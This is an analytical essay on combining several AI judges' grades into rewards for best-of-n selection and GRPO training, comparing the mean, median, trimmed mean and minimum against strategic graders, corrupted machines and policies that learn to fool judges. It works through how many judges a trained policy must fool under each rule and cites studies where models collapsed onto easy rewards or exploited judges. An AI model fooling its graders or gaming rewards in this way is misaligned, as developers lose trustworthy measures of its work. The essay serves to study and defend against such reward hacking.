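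Taking the median of each grade separately can also produce contradictory results with a rubric. Suppose a legal memo passes only if it cites the right statute and applies it correctly. The first judge marks both as correct and passes the memo. The second marks only the citation as correct and the third only the application, so both fail it. By the median, the citation and the application are both correct, but the memo fails.

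The mean avoids this problem in the common case where the overall grade is a weighted average of the separate grades. Suppose three judges grade accuracy and clarity 9 and 1, 1 and 9, and 9 and 9, and each judge's overall grade is the average of the two. The medians are 9 for accuracy, 9 for clarity and 5 overall, while the means are all 6.33. The mean also fails for products and for conditions such as the one on the memo. The average estimates of Dietrich and List's experts multiply to 3,090 billion euros, but their average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

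One fix is to combine the judges' views on each point and derive the overall verdict from the results. The memo in the example then passes. But the second judge, whose own verdict is a fail, now has an incentive to give a false answer on the citation. If it rejects the citation, the majority on that point turns to no and the memo fails.

Dietrich and List prove that this trade-off is unavoidable when three or more issues depend on each other in a way that comparing two at a time cannot capture. In such cases, no rule can at once be immune to manipulation, accept every consistent set of judgments, always return a consistent set, treat the graders equally and stay neutral when the group splits between two complete sets of judgments, so a developer has to give up one of these properties. Computing a single overall grade per grader and taking the median of those grades avoids the contradiction,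 but then the result cannot be explained in terms of the separate issues.

### Graders who report probabilities

When judges report a probability for every grade instead of a single grade, the question of whether they can manipulate the combined result comes up again. Taking the median probability for each grade doesn't work, because the medians may not add up to 1.

Laraki and Varloot solve this by using cumulative probabilities, the probabilities that the grade is at or below each threshold. They call a rule level-strategyproof if no grader can bring the combined cumulative probability closer to their own at any threshold by misreporting. The simplest such rule, the middlemost-cumulative, takes the median at each threshold. In the table, three judges grade on a scale of 6, 7 and 8.

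| Judge's belief | Probability of 6 or less | Of 7 or less | Of 8 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 or 8, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 with 20%, 8 with 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined distribution gives 20% to a 6, 30% to a 7 and 50% to an 8. Taking the median probability for each grade separately would have given 20%, 0% and 50%, which add up to only 70%. Cumulative probabilities prevent this problem because each judge's figures rise from left to right, so their medians must rise too. Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because, in their terms, the thresholds are linked only in pairs.

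Cumulative probabilities also respect the order of the grades. Under the usual distance measures for lists of probabilities, a judge certain of the lowest grade is as far from a judge certain of the second-lowest as from one certain of the highest. If we instead compare cumulative probabilities at each grade threshold, the first judge is closer to the second than to the third.

Laraki and Varloot stress one weakness of the middlemost-cumulative, which is that it can hide disagreement between judges. If three judges are certain of 6, 7 and 8 respectively, the result is 7 with certainty. Their alternative, the proportional-cumulative, would give each of the three grades a probability of one third. It uses evenly spaced phantoms at each threshold, and they prove that it is the only level-strategyproof rule that divides probability proportionally in this way. They also use it as the basis for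 a version of majority judgment in which voters can express doubt.

Training still needs one number per output, and turning the combined distribution into a number can undo the protection. The combined distribution in the table has a mean of 7.3, and the second judge's own has a mean of 7. If that judge falsely reports 50% for a 6, 30% for a 7 and 20% for an 8, the combined probability of 7 or less rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the mean falls to exactly 7. The rule protects each threshold separately, but the mean adds the thresholds together, so a judge can accept a less accurate result at one threshold to bring the mean closer to its own. Taking the median grade of the combined distribution avoids this, because whether that median lies at or below a given grade depends on a single threshold.

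## What changes when the graded model is the strategist?

Strategy-proofness theorems concern graders who misreport their grades. The policy changes during training, but the graders are language models that the developer chose beforehand, and they have no stake in the reward. Best-of-n selection and GRPO both favour the outputs that earn the highest reward, so the pressure on the aggregation rule comes from the choice of output, even if the policy has no plan to deceive anyone.

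Let $g_j(y)$ be the grade that judge $j$ gives output $y$, and let $A$ be the aggregation rule. Training searches for the $y$ that maximizes $A(g_1(y), \dots, g_n(y))$.

| | Strategic grader | Strategic output |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The output and the other graders' reports | The judges and the rule |
| What varies | One grader's report | The output, and with it every grade |
| Goal | A result near the grader's true grade | The highest possible result |

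Moulin's theorem and related proofs cover only the middle column. Even if every judge reports the grade it arrives at, the reward can still be wrong because the search has found an output that a judge grades incorrectly.

No useful rule is immune to a policy that learns to fool the judges. If a rule returns the shared grade when all judges agree, an output that fools them all into giving a 10 gets a reward of 10. A constant reward of 6 avoids this but teaches the policy nothing. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about a learning system that always returns zero. Rules should therefore be compared by how hard it is for the policy to find an output that gets more reward than its quality deserves. Theoretical work on strategic candidacy, bribery in elections, and learning from corrupted machines is more relevant to this than work on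 strategy-proofness.

### When the candidates act

In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) study elections in which the candidates, rather than the voters, act strategically by deciding whether to enter. A voting procedure is candidate stable if a losing candidate can never change the winner by withdrawing. They prove that with three or more candidates, every candidate-stable procedure that elects a unanimous favourite is a dictatorship.

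An example in the 1998 draft by Dutta and colleagues shows how a losing candidate can benefit by withdrawing. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority vote first decides between A and B, and the winner then faces C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C. If A withdraws, B beats C. A candidate A who shares the first voter's ranking prefers B to C, and so would rather withdraw.

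The theorem covers procedures that use only the voters' rankings. Grades avoid the problem if each judge grades each output on its own, because an output's mean or median grade then doesn't depend on which other outputs are in the group. So removing a losing output from best-of-n selection never changes the winner. If judges see all the outputs side by side and rank them, the theorem applies again.

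GRPO brings back some of this dependence when it converts rewards to advantages. Rewards of 7, 6, 6 and 5 give the two middle outputs an advantage of zero. If the last output had earned a 1 instead of a 5, their advantage would be 0.43, so one terrible output makes two mediocre ones more likely. But training does not encourage the policy to sacrifice outputs in this way, because GRPO adjusts each output according to its own advantage, and the terrible one has an advantage of −1.71.

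The theory of strategic candidacy has limited use here because its candidates can only choose whether to enter, while the model being trained can also change how a candidate looks to the judges.

### Three exploits on one scale

Suppose five judges grade from 0 to 10 and all give an honest output a 7. The table compares that output with three others that a search might find instead. The figures are direct calculations, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and the lowest grade.

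| Grades | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 (honest) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10, 10, 6, 6, 6 | 7.6 | 7.33 | 6 | 6 |
| 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 | 5.8 | 6.33 | 9 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

In the second row, two judges badly overrate an output that deserves a 6, so it beats the honest output under the mean and the trimmed mean, but not under the median. In the third row, three judges overrate an output that deserves a 1. The two correct grades pull the mean and the trimmed mean below 7, but the median is still 9. The output in the last row beats the honest output under all three rules.

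Of these four rules, only the minimum ranks the honest output first every time. A fifth rule, the mean minus the standard deviation, also does so, with rewards of 5.64, 1.88 and 4.20 against 7 for the honest output, but it fails on other patterns. If three of the five judges overrate an output that deserves a 7 and the grades are 10, 10, 10, 7 and 7, this rule gives a reward of 7.33, while the minimum stays at 7.

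The grades in the last row don't show whether the 1 is correct. The output may have fooled four judges, or it may be excellent and one judge misread it or returned text the parser couldn't handle. In the second case, taking the minimum gives a 9-point output a reward of 1, and training makes similar outputs less likely.

Such accidents can be common. Acharya and colleagues measured two average failure rates, the higher of which was 3.38%. At that rate, if failures are independent and each one records a zero, about 16% of outputs graded by five judges get at least one false zero. The minimum gives all of these outputs a reward of zero. It takes three false zeros to bring the median to zero, which happens for about 0.04% of outputs.

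The minimum also has its own exploit. If the grades are 8, 8, 8, 8 and 5, the strictest judge alone determines the reward. An output that fools only that judge raises the reward from 5 to 8, while the median stays at 8.

### How many judges the policy must fool

*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) studies an outsider who wants a particular candidate to win and can rewrite some voters' ballots. In the simplest version, the outsider tries to bribe as few voters as possible. In another, each voter has a price and the outsider has a budget. This setting fits training better than Moulin's does, with the policy as the briber and the judges it fools as the bribed voters.

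For order statistics, the count follows from the definition. Suppose the reward is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ grades, and the policy needs it to reach some target that every honest grade misses. At most $k - 1$ grades may then stay below the target, so the policy must fool $n - k + 1$ judges. Conversely, any $k$ judges that grade below the target can veto the output. For five judges the numbers are:

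| Reward | Judges to fool | Judges needed to veto |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade (minimum) | 5 | 1 |
| Second lowest | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Second highest | 2 | 4 |
| Highest grade (maximum) | 1 | 5 |

The two columns always add up to $n + 1$, so each extra judge that the policy must fool reduces the number of judges needed for a veto by one. The second lowest grade may be a reasonable compromise for a developer who fears both exploits and parsing failures, because it tolerates one false zero and still requires the policy to fool four judges.

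The mean rises with each judge the policy fools. If five judges would honestly give a 7, fooling one into giving a 10 raises the mean to 7.6. The median stays at 7 until the policy fools three judges into giving a 10, then jumps to 10. To reach a reward of 9, the policy must therefore fool four judges under the mean but only three under the median.

In the priced version of the problem, some judges take more effort to fool than others, and the task is to find the set that takes the least effort. Under an order statistic, the model can start with the easiest judges and stop when it has fooled enough. The choice is harder under the mean, because fooling one difficult judge may add more to the total than fooling two easy ones. Faliszewski and colleagues found that when voters have different weights and the candidate with the most support wins, bribery is easy to plan if every voter costs the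 same. With individual prices it becomes NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the election grows. This does not protect a panel of five, because there are only 32 possible sets of judges to fool.

GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the policy writes, so a natural measure of how hard a judge's flaw is to exploit in training is how rarely the policy's outputs trigger it. Suppose each of five judges has its own flaw and every output has an independent 5% chance of triggering each one. About 23% of outputs then fool at least one judge, but only 0.12% fool three or more, which is what it takes to fool the median. In a group of eight outputs, the chance that at least one output fools at least one judge is 87%, and the chance that at least one fools the median is 0.9%. A run with 10,000 groups would still include about 90 groups with an output that fools the median. Fooling the minimum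 would require triggering all five flaws in one output, which happens about once in three million outputs.

These figures assume that the flaws are unrelated. If one trick fools several judges at once, the median's advantage shrinks or disappears.

The comparison with bribery is also imperfect because a bribe changes only one voter's ballot, while all the judges read the same output. Flattery that raises three grades may make the other two judges grade more harshly, as in the row 9, 9, 9, 1, 1. Those two low grades reduce the mean but not the median, so a policy trained on the median can make an output much worse by two judges' standards if this helps to win over a third judge.

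### Panels that split into camps

The policy needs to fool fewer judges if some of them already give the output a high grade. Take the grades 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, which might come from judges that disagree about whether a confident legal memo misreads a statute. Fooling one of the strict judges into giving a 9 has these effects:

| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
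| Trimmed mean | 4.33 | 6.67 | 2.33 |
| Median | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 0 |

This is consistent with the median's breakdown point of three in five, because the median moves only as far as the honest 9s. But on a scale from 0 to 10, that move covers most of the available distance.

If the model fools one judge whose grade is at or below the median, the median can rise as far as the next grade above it. In a divided panel, the distance between those two grades can be the whole scale. The mean of five grades can rise by at most 2 points, whatever the other grades are. A larger panel reduces how far one fooled judge can move the mean, but not necessarily how far that judge can move the median. If 51 judges give a 2 and 50 give a 9, fooling one judge into changing a 2 to a 9 raises the median from 2 to 9 and the mean by 0.07.

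A policy trained against the median could score well by finding outputs on which the judges are almost evenly split and then raising one judge's grade. Developers can watch for this by recording the gap between the middle grade and the next one up. If that gap widens as the reward rises, a few judges are probably deciding the result.

### Corrupted machines

Robust statistics has a well-developed theory of hostile data in distributed learning, where many machines each hold part of the training data. At every step, each machine sends a central server a proposed change to the model. The server has to combine these proposals, much as a developer combines grades, even though some machines may be broken or under an attacker's control.

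Yin and colleagues analysed the median and the trimmed mean for this purpose. Let $M$ be the number of machines, $N$ the number of examples on each and $\alpha$ the share that is corrupted. They prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ reflects the typical error of one honest machine. Adding machines shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. For judges, this suggests that a larger panel averages out the noise in honest judges' grades but doesn't help against exploits if the policy can fool the same share of the panel.

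The trimmed mean achieves this rate if the share the server trims from each end is at least as large as the share the attacker controls, so the designer has to estimate an upper limit on the attacker's share. The median doesn't require this estimate, but it has an additional error of order $1/N$ when honest proposals are skewed, so it matches the best rate only if each machine holds enough data.

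In the experiments, 40 machines learned to recognise handwritten digits. Two of them trained on false labels, with every 0 marked as a 9, every 1 as an 8 and so on. The false labels reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The corrupted machines sent no extreme values, so moderate errors were enough to damage the mean considerably.

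*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) presents an attack that reverses the ranking by moving the median further than the mean. The corrupted machines all report the same value, slightly off-centre but still within the normal spread of honest values. In the paper's example, an attacker controls 24 of 50 machines, so it needs two honest values above its own to make a majority. About two honest machines in 50 will lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average by chance. If the corrupted machines all report a value at that distance, that value becomes the median. The mean moves by only 48% of 1.75, or 0.84 standard deviations.

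Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 12 of 51 machines corrupted and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Plain averaging held up best, because the uncorrupted machines diluted the shift to about 0.36 standard deviations. In a harder image task, with 20% of machines corrupted and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 28% under averaging and by 45% under the trimmed mean. They still advise against averaging, because a single machine can wreck it with one huge value.

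A fooled judge can behave in the same way. A flaw that raises a grade from 6 to 7.5 looks like ordinary disagreement, and no rule that discards outliers will remove it. If two judges in a panel of five are fooled into grading high enough, the median becomes the highest of the three honest grades. If honest grades follow a bell curve, that grade is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the curve's centre. Like the attack, training pushes in the same direction at every step, so small errors can add up.

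Both papers assume that honest machines scatter around the correct answer and that the attacker controls a fixed share of the machines. Neither assumption fits a panel of AI judges well. Acharya and colleagues point out that judges fail on particular outputs, whereas a corrupted machine is corrupted for a whole round. They add that panels are small, with 3 to 13 judges, and that grading for evaluation has no repeated learning loop in which errors accumulate. Using the grades as training rewards creates such a loop. The share of fooled judges can then rise during the run, from none of five on typical early outputs to three of five later, and a guarantee that held for the earlier share may no longer hold.

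### What a bounded scale changes

A corrupted machine can send any number, but a judge's grades stop at 10.

Consider a very large panel whose honest grades follow a bell curve around 6, and suppose a share $\alpha$ of the grades is forced to 10. The mean rises by $4\alpha$. The median rises until half of all grades lie above it. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest grades and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the rise is

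$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

for any share below one half. With a fifth of the grades forced to the top, the mean rises by 0.8 points and the median by about 0.32 standard deviations. The table converts this to points for two values of $\sigma$.

| Share forced to 10 | Rise in the mean | Rise in the median, $\sigma = 1$ | Rise in the median, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
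| 10% | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The median does better than the mean when few judges are fooled and honest judges mostly agree. It does worse once most judges are fooled, and it can do worse before that if honest grades vary widely. When 20% of judges are fooled, the two rules do equally well if the standard deviation of honest grades is about 2.5 points.

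When 20% of the grades are forced, a trimmed mean that drops 20% from each end removes all of them. But it also removes the lowest quarter of the honest grades, so it still rises by 0.42 standard deviations, slightly more than the median does.

None of this makes the mean safe, since a rise of 0.8 points can still reorder a group of similar outputs.

### A theorem about the easier reward

The model that answered "1" to a remainder problem came from a study in which Li and colleagues also prove a general result about combined rewards. It concerns two rewards of 0 or 1, a hard one such as correctness and an easy one such as brevity. For a given prompt, the policy chooses among three kinds of output:

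- outputs that earn neither reward;
- outputs aimed at the easy reward, which earn both rewards with probability $\eta$ and otherwise only the easy one;
- outputs aimed at the hard reward, which also earn both with probability $\eta$, and otherwise earn the hard reward alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing the rest of the time.

The theorem applies to every symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards alike) that gives more for one success than for none and never gives less for two than for one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the policy entirely to outputs aimed at the easy reward, whatever mix it starts from, because these outputs always earn something. If one success is worth $v$ more than none, their expected reward is higher by $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)v$.

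Even a small difference is enough. In one calculation, $\eta$ is 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the policy starts with 45% of its outputs aimed at the hard reward and 5% at the easy one. The hard-reward outputs become more common at first, but after 10,235 updates the easy-reward outputs make up 99% of the total.

The experiments show the same collapse. When Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-4B for correctness alone, it solved 63% of test problems within four attempts. When they trained it on the mean of correctness and brevity, it solved 22%, and its answers shrank to nine tokens. Training on the minimum also led to 22%, although the theorem doesn't cover the minimum, which gives no reward when only one criterion is met. The minimum probably failed because long correct solutions earned nothing, while short guesses were occasionally right and earned the full reward.

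### Whether the theorem applies to judges

With two pass-or-fail judges, one of them easier to fool, the mean meets the theorem's conditions on the combining rule, and so does the usual median, which equals the mean when there are only two grades. The theorem also assumes that outputs aimed at the easy reward are just as likely to earn both rewards as outputs aimed at the hard one. That is plausible when the rewards are for correctness and brevity, which are different qualities. It is less plausible when both judges grade the same quality, because a good output should pass both, while a trick that fools one doesn't make the other more likely to approve.

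The following example is a calculation made for judges, not a result from the paper. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and every judge passes it if it succeeds and fails it if it doesn't. A trick always fools exactly one judge. With two judges and the mean, an honest attempt earns $p$ on average and the trick earns 0.5, so the trick has the higher expected reward only on prompts hard enough that $p$ is below 0.5. With five judges, the threshold falls to 0.2.

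GRPO raises that threshold because it divides by the standard deviation. If all seven honest attempts in a group fail, the trick's reward of 0.2 is the only one above zero, and it gets the same advantage as a reward of 1 would. On average over all possible groups of one trick and seven honest attempts, the trick becomes more likely whenever $p$ is below about 0.30. With a hundred judges and one fooled, the trick earns 0.01, but the threshold is still about 0.22. Adding honest judges therefore lowers the trick's reward but barely reduces its effect on hard prompts. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, the threshold with a hundred judges would be 0.01.

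Li and colleagues found the same effect when they gave the easy reward a smaller weight. In their calculations for GRPO, the policy still converged on the easy reward at a weight of one thousandth, provided the two rewards never occur together and the hard one succeeds at most 20% of the time. They also trained a smaller Qwen model with one reward for correct answers and a second for negative answers, giving the second a weight between 0.1 and 0.5. At every weight they tried, nearly 100% of answers were eventually negative. Graded scores should reduce the problem somewhat, because the honest attempts in a group are less likely to all get exactly the same reward.

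The theorem also doesn't apply to the median of three or more pass-or-fail judges, but for a different reason. It requires that fooling one judge earn more than fooling none. With the median, if one judge is fooled and the rest correctly fail the output, the reward is zero, the same as for an output that fools nobody. In the example above, the trick therefore never gains.

But the argument applies again if the policy can easily fool a majority of the judges. With three judges, an output that reliably fools two always passes under the median, while an honest attempt passes only when it succeeds. The median does make that output harder to discover, because fooling one judge earns nothing unless another already passes the output, whereas the mean rewards each additional judge fooled. When Li and colleagues trained a policy on a simple sum of three rewards, for correct, short and negative answers,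 it first learned to give short answers, then short answers that were also negative. Correctness fell to about 5% of the level reached by training on correctness alone. They did not test the median.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar collapse with fixed-weight sums. They rewarded a model for correct answers, proper formatting and controlled length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. They think this happened partly because a sum gives the same reward to very different outputs, such as one that is only correct and one that is only well formatted. Their remedy, which raises the weight of whichever reward is lagging, helped most when the rewards measured clearly different things. It helped less with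 scores from learned reward models, which rise and fall together more. Judges' grades of a single quality should also rise and fall together.

The mean and the median both lose information about how the judges disagreed. The mean is 7.6 for both 10, 10, 6, 6, 6 and 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, although the first set of grades suggests that something fooled two judges. The median is 9 for both 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 and five 9s, so once three of the five judges are satisfied, a policy trained on the median gains nothing by fixing whatever the other two found wrong.

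## What do the mean and the median do with repeated grades from one judge?

When all the grades come from one judge, the policy only has to fool that judge, but a flawed answer may fool it on some calls and not on others. The mean and the median reward this partial success differently.

### What training maximizes

Averaging a judge's independent grades for an output reduces noise but doesn't change the expected reward. If each grade has an expected value of $m$, so does their mean. The output with the highest expected reward therefore stays the same, and if a flaw raises $m$ above what the output deserves, averaging doesn't remove that advantage.

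The median changes the expected reward itself. The first section described a judge that gives 8 on half of its calls, 7 on 30% and 6 on 20%. The expected mean of its grades is 7.3 for any number of calls. The expected median is 7.3 with one call, 7.44 with five and close to 7.5 with very many. A policy trained on the median therefore maximizes a different quantity, one that depends on the number of calls.

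An experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) comes close to averaging infinitely many calls. The judge was asked whether the solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and the reward was a rescaled measure of how strongly the judge's token scores favoured "Yes" over "No". This reward has no sampling noise, yet the policies still learned to exploit the judge. A judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 57% of a small policy's test answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge accepted a larger policy's solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

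### A flaw that works on some calls

The simplest case is a judge that accepts or rejects. Suppose a flawed output should be rejected, but each call accepts it with probability $p$. With five calls, the mean gives an expected reward of $p$. The median is a majority vote, so its expected reward is the probability that at least three calls accept. The table and the other worked examples below are direct calculations that assume independent calls.

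| Accepted per call | Mean | Trimmed mean, one from each end | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 59% |

The median nearly eliminates the reward for a flaw that fools the judge on one call in ten, but it increases the reward for one that fools the judge on more than half of them. It affects good outputs in the same way. If the judge accepts a correct but unusual answer on only 30% of calls, a majority vote cuts its expected reward to 16%.

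The curve also affects how fast a policy can learn to make the judge accept a flaw more often. Under the mean, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds one point of reward. Under a majority of five, it adds about 0.24 points when acceptance is near 10% and almost 1.9 points when it is near 50%. With a majority vote, small improvements therefore add little reward while the judge rarely accepts the flaw, but much more once it accepts the flaw on nearly half of the calls.

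### The same problem with graded outputs

Suppose a flawed output gets a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 2 otherwise, perhaps because the judge detects a fabricated citation on only 40% of its calls. An honest output always gets a 7. The flawed output's expected grade is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, so the honest output has the higher expected reward when the grades are averaged, however many calls the developer makes.

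Under the median, the flawed output gets a 9 whenever most of the calls miss the problem. Its expected median is 6.78 with five calls, 6.97 with seven, 7.13 with nine and 7.51 with fifteen. From nine calls on, the flawed output scores higher on average than an honest one. With very many calls the median is almost always 9, so a developer who adds calls to make the reward more reliable also makes this exploit succeed more often.

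The reverse can also happen, with the mean favoring the flawed output and the median favoring the honest one. If a flawed output gets a 10 with probability 0.3 and a 6 otherwise, its mean is 7.2, which is higher than the honest output's 7. Its expected median is lower than 7, at 6.65 with five calls and 6.20 with fifteen.

In general, let a flawed output get a high grade $h$ with probability $p$ and a low grade $l$ otherwise, while an honest output always gets a grade $c$ between them. The flaw pays under the mean if

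$$p > \frac{c-l}{h-l}$$

With many calls, the flaw raises the median grade if $p$ is above one half. It raises the mean grade if $p$ is above 71% in the first example and 25% in the second. So the mean protects better when the judge lowers the grade a lot for a detected flaw, and the median protects better when a detected flaw lowers the grade only a little but an undetected one raises it a lot.

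### Why averaging can still change what GRPO reinforces

The argument from expected rewards doesn't carry over exactly to GRPO, where a small gap in reward can count as much as a large one. If a group has the first flawed output and seven honest outputs that all get a 7, the flawed output has an advantage of 2.65 whenever its reward is above 7 and −2.65 whenever it is below.

| Calls | Mean: chance of beating 7 | Mean: expected advantage | Median: chance of beating 7 | Median: expected advantage |
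|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.53 | 60% | +0.53 |
| 5 | 34% | −0.86 | 68% | +0.97 |
| 15 | 22% | −1.50 | 79% | +1.52 |

With a single call, GRPO makes the flawed output more likely even though its expected reward is lower. Averaging five calls makes it less likely, so repeated calls do more here than save training time. Taking the median of five calls favors the flawed output even more than a single call does, although the expected median is still below 7.

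The example is extreme because the honest grades never vary. If they varied, the size of the flawed output's reward would matter more. Under Dr. GRPO, the flawed output's expected advantage is −0.70 with the mean, regardless of the number of calls. With the median, it is −0.19 for five calls and +0.12 for nine.

### Selecting the luckiest grade

Best-of-n selection favours outputs with lucky grades, even when all outputs are equally good (see the first section). If the judge grades 32 such outputs once each, and the noise in each grade is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's grade is about 2.07 points too high on average.

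The mean of five calls has a standard deviation of 0.45 points, which reduces the winner's overrating to about 0.93 points. The median of five has a standard deviation of 0.54, which reduces it to about 1.11. The median needs seven calls to remove about as much of this noise as the mean does with five.

If the outputs differ in quality, noise also often keeps the best one from being chosen. If true quality has a standard deviation of half a point, choosing the best of 32 outputs with noise-free grades would gain 1.03 points of true quality over a random choice. With noisy grades, the gain is 0.46 points from one call per output, 0.71 from the median of five calls and 0.77 from the mean of five.

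### Errors with heavy tails

The mean has this advantage only if extreme errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards that are the sum of true quality $V$ and an error $X$. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose a developer keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the remaining outputs rises without limit. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality falls back to that of an unselected output. An extremely high reward then almost always comes from one huge error and gives almost no information about quality.

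They prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards with almost no penalty while being no better than the starting model. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output with an enormous error.

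Averaging does not remove a heavy tail, because one bad grade in five can badly distort the mean, while it takes three to do the same to the median. Suppose 1% of calls return a grade 100 points too high because the parser picks up a percentage from the judge's text. With five calls for each of 32 outputs, there is an 80% chance of at least one such error. A single error raises the affected output's mean by 20 points, so that output wins regardless of quality. The chance that any output gets three such errors, and so a wrong median, is about 0.03%.

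A bounded scale removes most of this difference. In the previous section, forcing a fifth of the grades to 10 raised a mean of 6 by only 0.8 points, less than two standard deviations of the ordinary noise in the mean of five grades above. A bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, as Kwa and colleagues note, but a judge can still be fooled into giving a 10.

They also tested two reward models, which are trained to output a score directly and have no fixed scale. One model's rewards on random text were roughly bell-shaped, as were the other's on 16,000 texts from a chat model. This suggests light-tailed errors, though the second model's rewards on random text were ambiguous. The tests measured how rewards differ between texts, so they don't show how much a judge's grades vary when it rereads the same text.

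### How large the noise is

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured that variation by having two OpenAI models grade answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in the grades, and noise between calls for 44.7%. If the calls were independent, averaging five grades would reduce the noise share to about 14%. But GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, which usually differ less than answers to different questions. In this study, the average gap between competing responses was 0.19 to 0.36 points.

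Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) use a measure that fits GRPO better. Their paper, *Thomson*, describes training a model for legal, tax and journalistic work, mostly with AI judges as the source of reward. Before using a judge, they had it grade several outputs to each prompt, each of them several times. They divided the standard deviation of the outputs' expected grades by the standard deviation of repeated grades of one output. The ratio is near 1 when real differences between outputs are about as large as the noise in the grades, and near 0 when a judge's grades are unrelated to the output.

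Chen and colleagues found that this ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, and they rejected judge set-ups whose grades were mostly noise. They checked separately whether the grades matched expert opinion, since they did not treat a high ratio as proof of a good judge. A flaw that fools the judge on every call would count as a real difference and could increase the ratio.

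Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give a formula for how such noise affects GRPO. Take an output whose true quality is one standard deviation from its group's average. If $\rho$ is the ratio of real differences to noise, $G$ the group size and the noise bell-shaped, the advantage has the correct sign with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

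where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to groups of eight. The row for the median treats its noise as bell-shaped too, which is approximately true.

| Reward | Correct sign if one call has $\rho = 0.5$ | Correct sign if one call has $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 70% | 86% |
| Mean of five | 88% | 99% |
| Median of five | 84% | 98% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from making more calls under either rule. (How much repeated calls improve agreement with correct answers is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

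Some outputs have noisier grades than others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats each output's mean grade and variance as unknown, and divides a fixed number of judge calls among the outputs to keep the largest error small. Suppose the grades of seven outputs have a standard deviation of one point and those of an eighth have a standard deviation of two. If 40 calls are split equally, the eighth output's mean grade has a standard deviation of 0.89. Giving the eighth output 14 or 15 calls and the others three or four each brings the standard deviation of every output's mean grade to about 0.52.

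Giving extra judge calls to outputs with noisy grades works with the mean because the calls don't change the expected reward, but they do change the expected median. The flawed output that gets a 9 or a 2 has very noisy grades, so it would receive extra calls, and its expected median would rise from 6.78 with five calls to 7.51 with fifteen.

### Variation that repeated calls miss

All these gains require the grades to differ from call to call. Zheng and colleagues asked three judges to grade travel plans for several people at temperature 0, five times each unchanged and 55 times with changes in wording, order or formatting that didn't affect the plan's quality. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, gave each unchanged plan the same grade every time, so the mean and median of its five calls both equal a single grade. When the wording changed, its grades varied, with a variance of up to 1.72 on a scale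 from 1 to 10.

For the better plans with eight people, the average variance across the three judges was 0.42 between identical calls and 1.10 between differently worded versions. Repeated calls can't average out the variance due to wording, because every call uses the same wording. The policy generates that wording, so training can favour whichever version the judge happens to grade higher.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge. Its repeated verdicts agreed more, but their estimate of how much the verdicts depended on the prompt's wording rose nearly fivefold. A judge can therefore give consistent grades when asked the same question repeatedly, yet decide differently if the developer rephrases it.

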